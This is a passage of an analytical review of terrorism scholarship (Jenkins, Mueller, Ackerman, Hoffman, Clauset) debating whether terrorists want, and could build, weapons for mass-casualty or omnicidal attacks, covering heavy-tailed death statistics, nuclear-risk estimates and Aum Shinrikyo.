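# Terrorism scholars' skepticism about mass-casualty and omnicidal terrorism

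## The terms of the dispute and the record of terrorist killing

Many scholars of terrorism doubt that terrorists are likely to kill on a vast scale. They argue that most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as they can, and that the few groups that did try failed to build weapons capable of it. A threat requires both intent and capability. John Mueller, in *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* (2005), gives the American Communist Party as an example of intent without capability, describing dedicated conspirators who wanted to topple democracy and capitalism but never had the means. The dispute affects how much governments should spend on security. It also matters to people who study existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or civilisation collapses, because some of them worry about what a small group could do with a dangerous enough technology.

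Most of the argument comes from four writers. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is known for claiming that terrorists want an audience more than a high death toll. Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks that governments and the media wildly exaggerate what terrorists can do. Gary Ackerman works mainly on the motives and capabilities of non-state groups that might seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to his University at Albany profile. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, claims that scholars of existential risk have studied dangerous technologies but have hardly studied who would use them to destroy the world.

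Jenkins, Mueller and Ackerman hold different views. In 2005 Mueller quoted warnings Jenkins had made three decades earlier, including one that nuclear power might provide terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and added, "We continue to wait." But in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), Mueller and Mark Stewart quote Jenkins with approval on how few and how incompetent America's terrorists are. Ackerman's position is further from theirs. In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn and Ackerman rate the chance of terrorists destroying humanity as extremely low, but think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would like to.

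### Four things that come apart

People discussing catastrophic terrorism tend to conflate attacks that kill many people, attacks that use CBRN weapons, attacks that could end civilisation, and the wish for every human to die.

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people without using a CBRN weapon. Mueller points out that skyscrapers and airplanes had both existed for about a century, so a similar attack could have happened long before. The anthrax letters that followed that autumn carried a biological weapon and killed five people. A CBRN weapon is a "weapon of mass destruction" only if it works well enough to kill on a large scale, and most of the CBRN devices that terrorists have used have not worked that well.

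Even a real weapon of mass destruction would usually fall far short of ending civilisation. A terrorist nuclear bomb in New York would be a catastrophe, Kallenborn and Ackerman write, "especially for New Yorkers", but it would threaten humanity only through a long chain of consequences. They reserve the term "existential terrorism" for non-state violence that might end humanity or collapse civilisation, whether or not the attackers intend it to. A group with ordinary political aims could therefore, in principle, commit existential terrorism by wrecking a safeguard against some other global disaster.

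A group can want to kill everyone without having a weapon. The Gaia Liberation Front stated this wish in a manifesto that called humankind an "alien species" and a "cancer" to be expunged from the planet. Some other groups had apocalyptic plans that included survivors, so they were not omnicidal in the strict sense of wanting every human being dead. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small enlightened cadre. The leader of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people in 1995, expected to emerge from the apocalypse as a new Christ.

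### Lightning, deer and bathtubs

Mueller's case starts from the death toll. *Overblown* (2006), his book about how politicians and what he calls the "terrorism industry" inflate threats, gives a lifetime risk of 1 in 80,000 as its main figure. The astronomer Alan Harris calculated this as the chance that any one person in the world would be killed by an international terrorist over an 80-year life, at the rates of the time and including 9/11. In a world of 6.5 billion people, that is roughly a thousand deaths a year. The risk of being killed by an asteroid or comet is about the same.

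The comparisons with everyday American risks are better known. Mueller estimated in 2005 that international terrorism, including 9/11, had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning, car accidents caused by deer, or allergic reactions to peanuts. He estimated in a 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, *Some Reflections on What, if Anything, "Are We Safer?" Might Mean*, that bombings by al-Qaeda and similar groups outside war zones had killed about 900 people worldwide in the five years after 9/11. More than 1,500 people drowned in American bathtubs over the same period. If terrorists had carried out another 9/11 every three months for five years, an individual American's chance of dying in one of the attacks would still have been 0.02 percent.

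Mueller argues that since the attacks do so little damage, most of the harm must come from the reaction to them. The direct economic losses of 9/11 came to tens of billions of dollars, while by 2005 the budget of the new Department of Homeland Security alone was approaching $50 billion a year. The response to the anthrax letters was expected to cost the US Postal Service about $5 billion, or $1 billion for each death. According to one study Mueller cites, more than a thousand Americans died on the roads before the end of 2001 because they drove instead of flying. Mueller also includes the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, arguing that neither would have been politically possible without 9/11.

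The wars are the largest of those costs and the easiest to dispute, since a government may already have reasons to invade, and an attack may only make the invasion easier to justify to the public. Critics also argue that if fear predictably forces governments into expensive measures, the expense is part of the harm an attack does, and counting only deaths understates that harm. Clark Kent Ervin, a former homeland security official who replied to Mueller's Cato essay, objected to the whole method, which he called "argumentum ad statisticum". The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg objected to the comparison with bathtub deaths because bathtubs, unlike terrorists, are not conspiring to kill more people next year.

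Recent counts use a wider definition than Mueller's, because they include domestic attacks and attacks in war zones. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks in 2025, about half of the 2015 peak of 10,882 deaths. Only one percent of the 2025 deaths occurred outside countries affected by conflict, which fits Mueller's picture well. The deadliest single attack killed 120 people in 2025 and 237 in 2024, but the deadliest in 2023, the Hamas-led assault on Israel, killed more than 1,100. That is over a third of the 9/11 death toll, whereas Mueller and Stewart had written five years earlier that scarcely any terrorist act had done even a tenth of the damage of 9/11.

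### What a low average leaves out

Mueller and Stewart's figures show why an average can mislead. Between 2002 and 2016, terrorists killed 117 people in the United States, an annual risk of about 1 in 39 million. Counting from 1970 instead raises the risk about tenfold, to 1 in 4 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from the September 11 attacks, as 2001 accounts for 2,982 of the 3,463 deaths between 1970 and 2016.

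Statisticians call this pattern heavy-tailed. Most events are small, but rare ones are so large that past averages are a poor guide to the worst case. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2007) contrast this pattern with human height, which has no such tail. If the heights of Americans followed a power law, the best-known heavy-tailed curve, with the same average as now, some 60,000 of them would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

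Clauset and colleagues used a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968, of which 9,101 had killed someone. The fatal attacks killed 4.35 people on average, and the deadliest, at the World Trade Center, killed 2,749. Among attacks with at least twelve deaths, the frequency of attacks that killed *x* people was proportional to *x* to the power −2.38, so attacks at least ten times as deadly were about 24 times as rare. 9/11 lay on the same curve as the truck bombs and shootings. The general pattern held after the Cold War ended, and it held for explosives, firearms, fire and knives taken separately. Rich countries suffered fewer attacks than the rest of the world, but a larger share of theirs were severe.

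Clauset and colleagues suggest that death tolls follow such a curve because of a contest between plotters and the state. If the potential toll of an attack grows exponentially with the time spent planning it, while the chance that the plot survives undetected shrinks exponentially, the tolls of the attacks that actually happen will follow a power law. This is a toy model, as they acknowledge, but it captures how a process that stops nearly every ambitious plot will still let a very large one through now and then. Mueller's examples of bungled plots can obscure this.

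Six years later Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely an attack the size of 9/11 had been. They used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed 9/11 so that it would not influence the estimate. The largest remaining attack was the 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

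A simplified version of their calculation starts with the 994 attacks in those forty years that killed ten or more people. If death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, the chance that any one of these attacks kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749 ÷ 10) to the power −1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. The chance that at least one of the 994 does so is about 32 percent. In the full method, they repeat the fit on 10,000 random resamplings of the data to show how much the estimate depends on chance variation in the record. They also fit two other curves whose tails thin out faster than a power law's.

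| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Forecast for 2012–2021 at 2,000 deadly attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, from 10 deaths up | 30% | 20–41% | 46% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% | none given |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 31% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | 19% |

A second, broader database gave 53 percent, but the interval (12 to 85 percent) is so wide that it shows little more than that the probability is well above zero. Clauset and Woodard conclude that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier. No attack of that size occurred between 2012 and 2021. That outcome was more likely than not under every curve in the table, so it is weak evidence about which curve is right. The forecasts also depend heavily on the number of deadly attacks per year. At 400 attacks they fall to between 4 and 12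 percent, and at 10,000 they rise to between 64 and 94 percent.

Several other statisticians questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, as Susan Paddock noted in the journal's *Editorial* (2013). Gentry White's *Discussion* of the paper (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to warn against forecasting from past rates. Going by history alone, a forecaster in 1864 would have expected no assassinations in the next forty years, but there were three. The record of those forty years would have led a forecaster in 1902 to expect five more in the twentieth century, but there was one. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2013) concedes that statistics offers no clear way to choose between tail models that fit the data but differ at the extremes. They lean toward the power law because it was the only one with a published mechanism to explain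 it, though which mechanism, if any, is correct remained in dispute.

In response to the heavy-tail objection, Mueller and Stewart point out that tornado deaths can also vary twentyfold from year to year, and nobody concludes that tornadoes defy analysis. This argument works against commentators who say the future of terrorism is unknowable, but not against Clauset and Woodard, whose analysis produced a numerical estimate.

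But the number weakens Mueller's case less than it might seem to. Under the simple power law above, attacks at least as deadly as 9/11 would kill about 9,600 people each on average and would occur about 0.38 times in forty years. That is some 90 deaths a year worldwide, still fewer than the number of people who drown in American bathtubs. The heavy tail does undermine Mueller's habit of calling 9/11 an aberration, because the record of smaller attacks would lead one to expect rare attacks of that size.

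These estimates concern attacks about the size of 9/11. Extended further, the same power law implies an attack with a million deaths about once in 400,000 years, but that figure is close to worthless. The log-normal and power-law estimates already differ by a factor of nearly three at 2,749 deaths, and the gap widens for larger attacks. The data also come almost entirely from attacks with guns, bombs and fire. Of the 10,878 attacks with casualties in the 2007 study, 19 involved chemical or biological weapons. A bomb can kill only the people near it, whereas a contagious pathogen copies itself and, as Kallenborn and Ackerman observe, has at first glance no upper limit to its spread. The true risk could be far above the curve if technology opens a route that no past attacker had, or far below it if no such route exists.

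JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, made its own power-law estimate for 9/11, 23 percent, in *Rare Events* (2009), but still warned against forecasting from such models because nobody can validate a model of events that have not occurred. Steven Aftergood's *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (2009) quotes the panel's warning that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon." Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their method assumes the process behind the attacks stays the same, which they think unlikely in the long run, and that it takes no account of who the attackers are. It treats a doomsday cult and a separatist car bomber alike. If more attackers came to want the largest possible toll, their estimates would reflect the change only after those people had attacked.

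## Do terrorists want to kill as many people as possible?

In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), his testimony to a committee of the California State Assembly, Jenkins argued that terrorists draw their power from fear and publicity and that most of them have no interest in destruction on a huge scale. He looked at motives because he had no expertise in bomb design and could not judge what terrorists could build. He recalled in The Washington Times (2007) that in the 1970s, people who designed nuclear weapons tended to think terrorists with the right material could make a crude bomb, while people who built the weapons doubted it.

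Jenkins's most famous sentence is "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead," which he said in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), a speech at an arms control conference. In *A Lot of People Watching*, the historian Alex Hobson (2023) traces the phrase to Jenkins's attempts to imagine nuclear terrorism. People now quote it as a general law of terrorism, but in the speech Jenkins offered it as a possible reason, apart from technical difficulty, why terrorists had not already used chemical weapons, biological weapons or ordinary explosives to kill on a large scale.

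### Why most groups would hold back

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Terrorists use violence to reach an audience.
2. Once an attack has the audience's attention, more deaths add little.
3. More deaths cost the group supporters, divide its members and invite reprisals.
4. So most groups kill fewer people than they could.

According to a RAND account of the institute's terrorism research, the audience matters because groups that use terrorism are usually small and weak, and shocking violence makes people overestimate their strength and the importance of their cause. But the claim about audiences is partly true by definition. Bale and Ackerman, in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, define terrorism as violence meant to influence people other than its victims. By that definition, someone who massacres a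 crowd purely to kill them is not a terrorist, so he cannot be a counterexample to Jenkins's claim. Bale and Ackerman include all violent non-state actors in their study, because a government has to worry about a chemical attack whether or not the attacker counts as a terrorist.

The idea that a few deaths are enough is easier to dispute. In 1985 Jenkins wrote that terrorists use "the minimum force necessary", a line his former RAND colleague Bruce Hoffman (1995) quotes in *Holy Terror*. But how much force is necessary depends on what the audience is used to. Hobson recounts that Jenkins noted early on that constant coverage makes attacks commonplace and weakens their effect, and that terrorists might change their targets or tactics in response. Three decades later, in *The New Age of Terrorism*, Jenkins gave the need for headlines as one reason why terrorism had become bloodier. The desire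 for attention, which once favoured restraint, can therefore lead terrorists to kill more people.

Mass killing can harm a terrorist group, but that does not deter every group. In 2008 Jenkins told the journalist James Kitfield, in *Expert says nuclear terrorism is not a major threat*, that al-Qaeda's indiscriminate killing had provoked a backlash among Muslims and put the group on the defensive in places such as Iraq. The prospect of that backlash had not prevented the killing, just as the prospect of reprisals had not prevented 9/11. Two months after the 9/11 attacks, Jenkins (2001), in *Terrorism*, told a Senate subcommittee that al-Qaeda's leaders would have known that the United States would respond with force, and that they could then present the response as an assault on Islam.

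In *Prospects For Nuclear Terrorism*, the psychiatrist Jerrold Post describes an unusually strong need to belong as common among people who join terrorist groups, and thinks it leaves them open to pressure from the group. That pressure favours restraint if most members would balk at a massacre, but it makes refusing harder if the leader wants one.

Counts of the deadliest attacks are relevant to the conclusion that most groups kill fewer people than they could. In RAND's *Unconquerable Nation* (2006), Jenkins counted the international terrorist attacks that killed at least 25 people. There were 11 in the 1970s, 19 in the 1980s, 12 in the 1990s, and 19 between 2000 and early 2006. A typical year had hundreds of international attacks, so these made up at most a percent or two of the total. Their frequency did, however, more than double after 2000.

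A low death toll does not prove restraint, because bombs fail and police catch plotters. Clauset and colleagues proposed a toy model in which the plots that police stop are enough to explain why large attacks are rare. Jenkins's 1977 speech contains better evidence of restraint. Terrorists at the time relied on submachine guns and dynamite, and they had not done all they could even with those. A lack of nuclear expertise does not explain why a group with dynamite doesn't use it on the largest crowd it can find.

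### Hoaxes instead of bombs

If terrorists want attention, a nuclear bomb is an expensive way to get it. Jenkins thought in 1975 that the attraction for them would be the fear and publicity that come with the word "nuclear". In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) rated a nuclear explosion and the deliberate spreading of radioactive material as the least likely threats, and expected hoaxes and low-level incidents instead. A hoax could alarm people as much as a real weapon if they could not tell the difference.

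The early record fitted this forecast. According to the 1977 speech, the US government recorded 288 threats or violent incidents at American nuclear facilities between 1969 and 1975. Of these, 240 were bomb threats and 22 were arson, attempted arson or suspicious fires. The only known casualty was a night watchman wounded by a fleeing intruder.

Jenkins also doubted that terrorists could turn a working bomb into political gains. To force a lasting change of policy, they would have to keep up the threat without anyone discovering or betraying them. If they used the bomb to win a homeland, their victims would have a population to retaliate against. Radioactive contamination had the further drawback that it would keep making people ill long after the group had achieved its aims.

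This reasoning assumes that terrorists have political aims and care whether they achieve them. Jenkins knew that some might not, and he called himself a "prudent agnostic" on whether terrorists would go nuclear. He thought the consequences could be serious enough to justify heavy security anyway.

### Terrorists with no audience but themselves

Hoffman challenged Jenkins's argument at a US Defense Department conference in June 1993, a few months after Islamist militants first bombed the World Trade Center. He granted that the case for restraint arguably still held for most secular terrorists. But he argued that religious terrorists see violence as a divine duty and act "for no audience but themselves". They have no wider public to alienate, and their enemies may include anyone outside their faith. He concluded that they were the terrorists most likely to use weapons of mass destruction.

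His main statistical evidence came from RAND's records for 1982 to 1989. Shi'a groups committed 247 international terrorist incidents, 8 percent of the total, but killed 1,057 people, 30 percent of all deaths. That is about 4.3 deaths per incident, compared with roughly 0.9 for everyone else. The gap is large, but an average of four deaths is not mass killing, and because deaths per attack are heavy-tailed, a few huge bombings could account for much of the difference. The figures also cover only one branch of one religion.

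Some of Hoffman's cases fit his thesis well. In the 1980s American white supremacists who believed that God had ordered a racial war stockpiled about 30 gallons of cyanide, which they planned to put into city water supplies. Others fit it less well, such as the plot by Jewish extremists in Israel to blow up five buses full of Arab passengers. The plotters sought permission from rabbis first and planned the explosions to spare Jewish passers-by, so they did want the approval of an audience, though a narrow one. They also saw violence as a means to an end, and plotted to destroy the Dome of the Rock partly to provoke a war that they believed would force the Messiah to intervene.

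Ackerman's testimony to a Senate committee, *Nuclear Terrorism* (2008), made a similar point about religious groups in general. Many have political wings, represent people in a particular territory whom an enemy could punish, or depend on donors less radical than themselves. He thought the content of a group's beliefs matters more than whether they are religious. The most dangerous ideologies teach that the world is hopelessly corrupt and needs purging to make way for a utopia, or that sacrificial violence washes away sins. In his view, even these are at most a contributing factor in a group's desire for nuclear weapons.

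### How Jenkins revised his claim

Hoffman's warning seemed more plausible after the Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin attack in 1995, and even more so after 9/11. The hijackers had a worldwide audience because they killed so many people. Jenkins had been right that terrorists want an audience, but that did not imply they want to keep deaths low.

In *The Future Course of International Terrorism*, Jenkins (1985) predicted that large-scale attacks would become more common but would not involve high technology or tools of mass destruction. This describes 9/11 fairly well, but the sarin attack less well. In his Senate testimony after 9/11, Jenkins said he still believed his original claim about most groups, but that the constraints were "neither universal nor immutable".

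By 2006 Jenkins had changed the sentence, writing in the RAND book that many terrorists, though not all, now "want a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". He attributed the change partly to competition for headlines. He also argued that long conflicts had brutalised terrorists, that ruthless members had pushed aside the fainthearted, and that religious fanatics who claimed God's mandate had replaced political ones. Some limits remained, since fanatical jihadists still argued about whether they could accept Muslim casualties and whether beheadings were counterproductive. But Jenkins thought they seemed ready to murder millions if necessary.

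This concession is bigger than the small change of wording suggests. The original claim was reassuring even if terrorists could build a terrible weapon, because most would not want to use it. But in 2006 Jenkins wrote that only a lack of means had kept recent jihadist attacks from causing greater carnage. If he is right, these groups' intentions offer almost no protection, and any reassurance has to come from their incompetence or from good security.

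### Nuclear terror without nuclear terrorism

In 2008 Jenkins returned to his old question in a book also called *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* It distinguishes nuclear terrorism, in which terrorists acquire and detonate a nuclear weapon, from nuclear terror, the fear that they will. Nuclear terrorism had never happened, but the fear of it had a long history. Jenkins told Kitfield that two in five Americans thought terrorists were likely to explode a nuclear bomb in an American city within five years. He described al-Qaeda as the first non-state nuclear power, even though it had no nuclear weapons.

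The distinction updates Jenkins's argument from the 1970s, since a group can get much of the publicity of a bomb without having one. But Jenkins did not think al-Qaeda wanted only publicity. It had tried to buy nuclear material in Sudan, where swindlers fooled it, and its leaders had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan. Jenkins suspected that bin Laden would have used a bomb if he had acquired one.

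Jenkins's skepticism in the book therefore rests partly on capability. Judith Miller writes in *Catastrophe Update*, her review of the book, that American troops in Afghanistan found crude diagrams of a nuclear weapon that left out the critical steps, and that Jenkins called nuclear terrorism a "long-shot possibility". He still considered the threat overblown in 2016. *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat*, a paper from that year, sets out his view and the opposing view of John Lauder, a former CIA official. Terrorists' intent also remains a concern. Sara Harmouch (2026) examines the strategic intent of al-Qaeda's senior leaders as part of a new warning about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction.

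### Wanting deaths and wanting a weapon

Ackerman told the Senate committee not to assume that a group seeking a CBRN weapon wants to kill as many people as possible, even if the weapon is nuclear, the deadliest kind. A group might want a nuclear weapon for its psychological effect, the economic and political chaos it would cause, its power to contaminate an important area, or the prestige of having a weapon that only states have had. Some people have a fetish for nuclear things. A group that expects its own destruction might want a last act of revenge. Another might keep a bomb to deter or blackmail its enemies, much as a state would.

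Wanting many deaths, wanting a CBRN weapon, and wanting that weapon *because* it kills many people are separate motives. The 9/11 hijackers wanted many deaths and used airplanes. The followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, a religious leader in Oregon, used a biological weapon to poison food and influence a local election, but their plan didn't require anyone to die. The white supremacists with the cyanide seem to have had all three motives, since they wanted poison as a means of mass killing.

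Jenkins's original argument applies most directly to whether terrorists want to kill many people. It applies much less to a group that wants a small radiological device to frighten people, and his forecast of hoaxes and low-level incidents implies that some groups would find nuclear material attractive. Ackerman also warned that a group with no prior interest in nuclear weapons might become interested if a nuclear-armed government collapsed or a willing insider turned up. Because capability would create intent in that case, studying the group's past statements would give little warning.

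### Who pursues CBRN weapons

Binder and Ackerman (2019) complain in *Pick Your POICN* that most research on CBRN terrorism relies on theorising or on a handful of famous cases. Their alternative, the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database, contains 517 events from 1990 to 2017, or about 18 a year worldwide. It covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", according to the project's own description, START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*. *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents pursue CBRN weapons, puts the number of actual uses at 224, or about eight a year.

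These numbers are small compared with the thousands of conventional attacks by terrorists, but they do not show that the people involved wanted few deaths. NDU Press (2018), the US National Defense University's publisher, reports a belief that many of the 517 cases were attempted attacks on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Binder (2025) describes a newer database of 593 events from 1990 to 2024. If the two use the same criteria, the pace slowed to about 11 events a year after 2017, though researchers may still find more plots from those years.

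In *Connections Can Be Toxic*, Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012) examined why some terrorist organisations pursue CBRN weapons and others do not by looking at the organisations' characteristics. Groups with alliances were more likely to pursue these weapons, as were groups based in authoritarian countries with relatively strong connections to the outside world. Contrary to earlier case studies, the researchers found no significant relationship between religious ideology and the pursuit of CBRN weapons.

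This counts against a simple version of Hoffman's thesis, but less than it might seem to. Hoffman was mainly concerned with mass killing, while Asal and colleagues studied the pursuit of CBRN weapons, which a group can want for other reasons. *Breaking taboos* covers 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 and finds that few pursued such weapons, so a real effect of religion could be hard to detect. "Religious" is also a very broad category, as Ackerman had pointed out. The result for alliances is hard to interpret as evidence of intent, because allies can supply the money and expertise that make a weapon seem feasible.

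### Attackers with nobody to alienate

Jenkins's argument works best for groups such as the IRA and the Basque separatist group ETA, which claimed to represent a population and needed some of its support. It may not always hold even for them. Jenkins told the Senate that authorities had uncovered an ETA plot to set off nearly two tons of explosives at a Madrid skyscraper resembling the World Trade Center, although the size of the bomb does not show how many people the plotters meant to kill.

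The argument applies much less to a closed sect, and hardly at all to someone who wants everyone dead, since such a person has no constituents to lose. It doesn't always apply to criminals either. Binder describes a separate database of CBRN crimes whose perpetrators often cared little about public safety and occasionally wanted to cause general harm. The Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) concludes that criminals can carry out attacks at least as sophisticated as those of ideological groups.

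In 1977 Jenkins wrote that a few of the people he called "lunatics", who usually act alone, might use a nuclear weapon if they somehow got one, though he thought most would do nothing worse than cause disruption. He noted that such people were behind many known schemes of mass murder, and said they were potential nuclear terrorists if judged by intent alone. But they were also the least able to acquire a weapon, and he thought that would remain so without a "quantum jump" in their capabilities or some outside change that made the task much easier.

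## Can terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, and does AI change the answer?

If many terrorists now want mass deaths, as Jenkins came to believe, then the risk depends largely on whether they can build the weapons. Mueller thinks they almost certainly cannot. His most detailed argument is about nuclear bombs, and he made it first in a 2008 conference paper and then in *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010). In the book, he accepts that terrorists might manage any single part of the job, but argues that they would have to manage every part and that their chance of doing so is "vanishingly small".

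### Twenty steps to a bomb

Mueller considers the route most analysts think is most likely, in which terrorists make a crude bomb from stolen highly enriched uranium. He divides the task into 20 steps. The plotters must find poorly guarded uranium, bribe insiders who will stay loyal, and carry the material across borders while the police hunt for it. They must set up a workshop without making the neighbours suspicious, recruit skilled people who will not quarrel or reveal the plot, and build a device they cannot test. Finally, they must smuggle the device, which may weigh a ton, into the target country and set it off.

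If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 20 is the chance of completing one, raised to the power of 20. Mueller considers a 50 percent chance per step absurdly generous to the terrorists, and one in three somewhat more realistic. Those two guesses give the single-attempt figures in the first two rows below. The rest of the table applies the same calculation to higher guesses and to a dozen attempts, about as many as Mueller can envision.

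| Chance at each step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 290 million |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 87,000 |
| 8 in 10 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 9 in 10 | 12% | 79% |

The result depends almost entirely on the guessed chance of success at each step. Raising that chance from one in three to nine in ten makes overall success more than 400 million times as likely, and nobody has data to show which guess is closer to the truth. Mueller himself calls the exercise tentative.

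He argues that even a hundred attempts, with a 50 percent chance of success at each step, would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bomb, and that each failed plot would show the authorities a gap to close. But this is reassuring only if each attempt's chance of success is already tiny. If the chance at each step is 90 percent, a dozen attempts will probably produce a bomb, even though any single attempt will probably fail.

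The assumption that the steps are independent is a bigger problem. Mueller tried to choose steps that have little effect on one another, and he notes that even a thousandfold correction to his odds of 1 in 3.5 billion would leave them at 1 in 3.5 million. A thousandfold may not be enough, because a group that is good at one step is likely to be good at others. Suppose that 99 groups in a hundred have a 50 percent chance at each step, and that the other one, with better scientists or a friendly government, has a 95 percent chance. The average chance per step is barely above 50 percent, so Mueller's method would give overall odds of about 1 in 880,000. The real odds for a group picked at random are about 1 in 280, almost entirely because of the one exceptional group.

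A more modest version of the argument withstands these objections. Mueller cites the security analyst Michael Levi's calculation that a group with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of ten barriers would have only about a 10 percent chance of clearing them all. Jenkins made a similar calculation with three barriers at 50 percent each, which gives a 12.5 percent chance of success. Given such odds, a group that has to stake its money and its members' lives on a single attempt may choose truck bombs instead. Even the 9/11 plot was much less demanding. It required 19 men, some basic flight training and a few hours of concentrated effort, and the plotters never had to trust criminals.

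### From one in three billion to better than even

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, estimated in 2004 that terrorists would probably destroy a great city with a nuclear bomb within a decade unless governments did more to stop them. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), he objects that Mueller misunderstands risk assessment. He says some of the 20 steps must be complete before anyone can try to acquire the uranium, so they should count as certain. Allison and Mueller partly disagree about what counts as an attempt. Treating those steps as certain raises the estimated success rate for plots that get that far, but not for a group just starting out. Allison also thinks some steps are unnecessary, such as having a technical team waiting in the target country.

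Allison's best objection concerns the theft. Mueller assumes that somebody will notice the missing uranium, so several of the later steps involve escaping a worldwide hunt and relying on accomplices who could collect a huge reward. Allison points to 18 documented cases of trafficking in highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and says that nobody had reported the material missing in any of them. An unnoticed theft would make all those later steps easier at once, and Mueller's multiplication leaves out that kind of link. But the police seized the material in those cases, and Mueller adds that the sellers caught by police did not have enough between them for one bomb.

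The two also disagree about how hard it is to make a bomb once a group has the material. Allison reports that Joe Biden, then a senator, asked the three main American nuclear weapons laboratories whether they could make one, and that they built a device from commercially available parts without breaking any law. This shows that the parts are easy to buy, but terrorists don't have a weapons laboratory's staff. Mueller quotes a book co-written by Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb whom Allison himself cites on how serious the danger is. The book judged that a bomb could be made, but "not on a tight schedule and not with high confidence."

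Garwin nonetheless told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, whoever caused it, was 20 percent a year. Allison's Harvard colleague Matthew Bunn built a model in 2006 that put the chance of nuclear terrorism at 29 percent over ten years. It predates Mueller's paper, so it is a rival estimate rather than a reply. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, show how little evidence was available for the model. Bunn assumed that a group trying to buy nuclear material on the black market would have a 20 percent chance of success, but the only groups known to have tried, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, had both failed.

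Downes and Hobbs write that expert estimates of the annual risk range from one in three billion to more than one in two. But the low figure, Mueller's, is per attempt, and the high one, Allison's, is per decade. Spread evenly over ten years, Allison's estimate comes to about 7 percent a year and Bunn's to about 3 percent, both still far higher than Mueller's.

Downes and Hobbs think numerical estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism have little value. They call it a "virtual risk", meaning that the evidence is too thin to support a probability, and compare it to the risk of an alien invasion. They also object that terrorists adapt to new defences, which a fixed chain of steps cannot represent. They think such models are most useful for finding out where experts disagree. Mueller's list and Bunn's model do partly overlap. Mueller calls finding the uranium the crucial step and supports locking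 up existing stocks, and in Bunn's model, too, the security of nuclear material is the best place to stop a plot.

Some of the estimates are old enough to check. Allison bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would happen by the end of 2014, and he lost. In 2018 he stood by his original estimate and put the chance of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher, but none happened. If the chance was 51 percent both times, there was about a 24 percent chance of no attack in either period, so the record is only weak evidence against his estimates. He had also assumed in 2004 that governments would do no more than they were already doing, but they did much more, including removing all weapons-usable material from over a dozen countries. The record is much stronger evidence against Garwin's estimate. At a constant 20 percent a year, the chance of no explosion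 from 2007 to late 2026 would be about 1 percent.

None of this confirms Mueller's figure of one in three billion, because we would also expect decades without such an attack if the risk were one in a thousand.

Allison also argues that because a bomb in Midtown Manhattan at noon could kill half a million people, the difference between a 1 percent and a 20 percent chance of an attack is relatively insignificant for policy. He defines risk as likelihood times consequences, so those chances correspond to 5,000 and 100,000 expected deaths, and either would justify a great deal of effort. But at Mueller's generous odds of one in a million, the expected toll is half a death per attempt. Allison's argument works only for people who, unlike Mueller, already accept that the chance is at least about 1 percent.

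### Thirteen deaths in Tokyo

There is at least a record of people trying to build chemical and biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited some of the country's best young scientists. In *WMD Terrorism*, Ackerman and Jacome (2018) describe its leader, Shoko Asahara, as having an almost fetishistic attraction to weapons of mass destruction. The cult experimented with biological agents for five years without success. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, a crowded, enclosed space, killed 13 people. About 5,500 people sought medical help, but doctors classified some 4,400 of them as worried but otherwise well.

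Skeptics can fairly ask who would succeed if Aum could not. But Aum did overcome one obstacle that Mueller emphasises, the need for secrecy. It ran a chemical weapons factory without attracting the attention of American intelligence. According to Allison, intelligence officials later said that the cult was "simply not on anybody's radar screen". Aum failed to kill thousands because its weapons worked badly, not because it was unable to keep them secret.

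One likely reason is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing. Even a talented scientist may not have it if they have never made a particular weapon. The government researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters had gained it by working with anthrax in his job.

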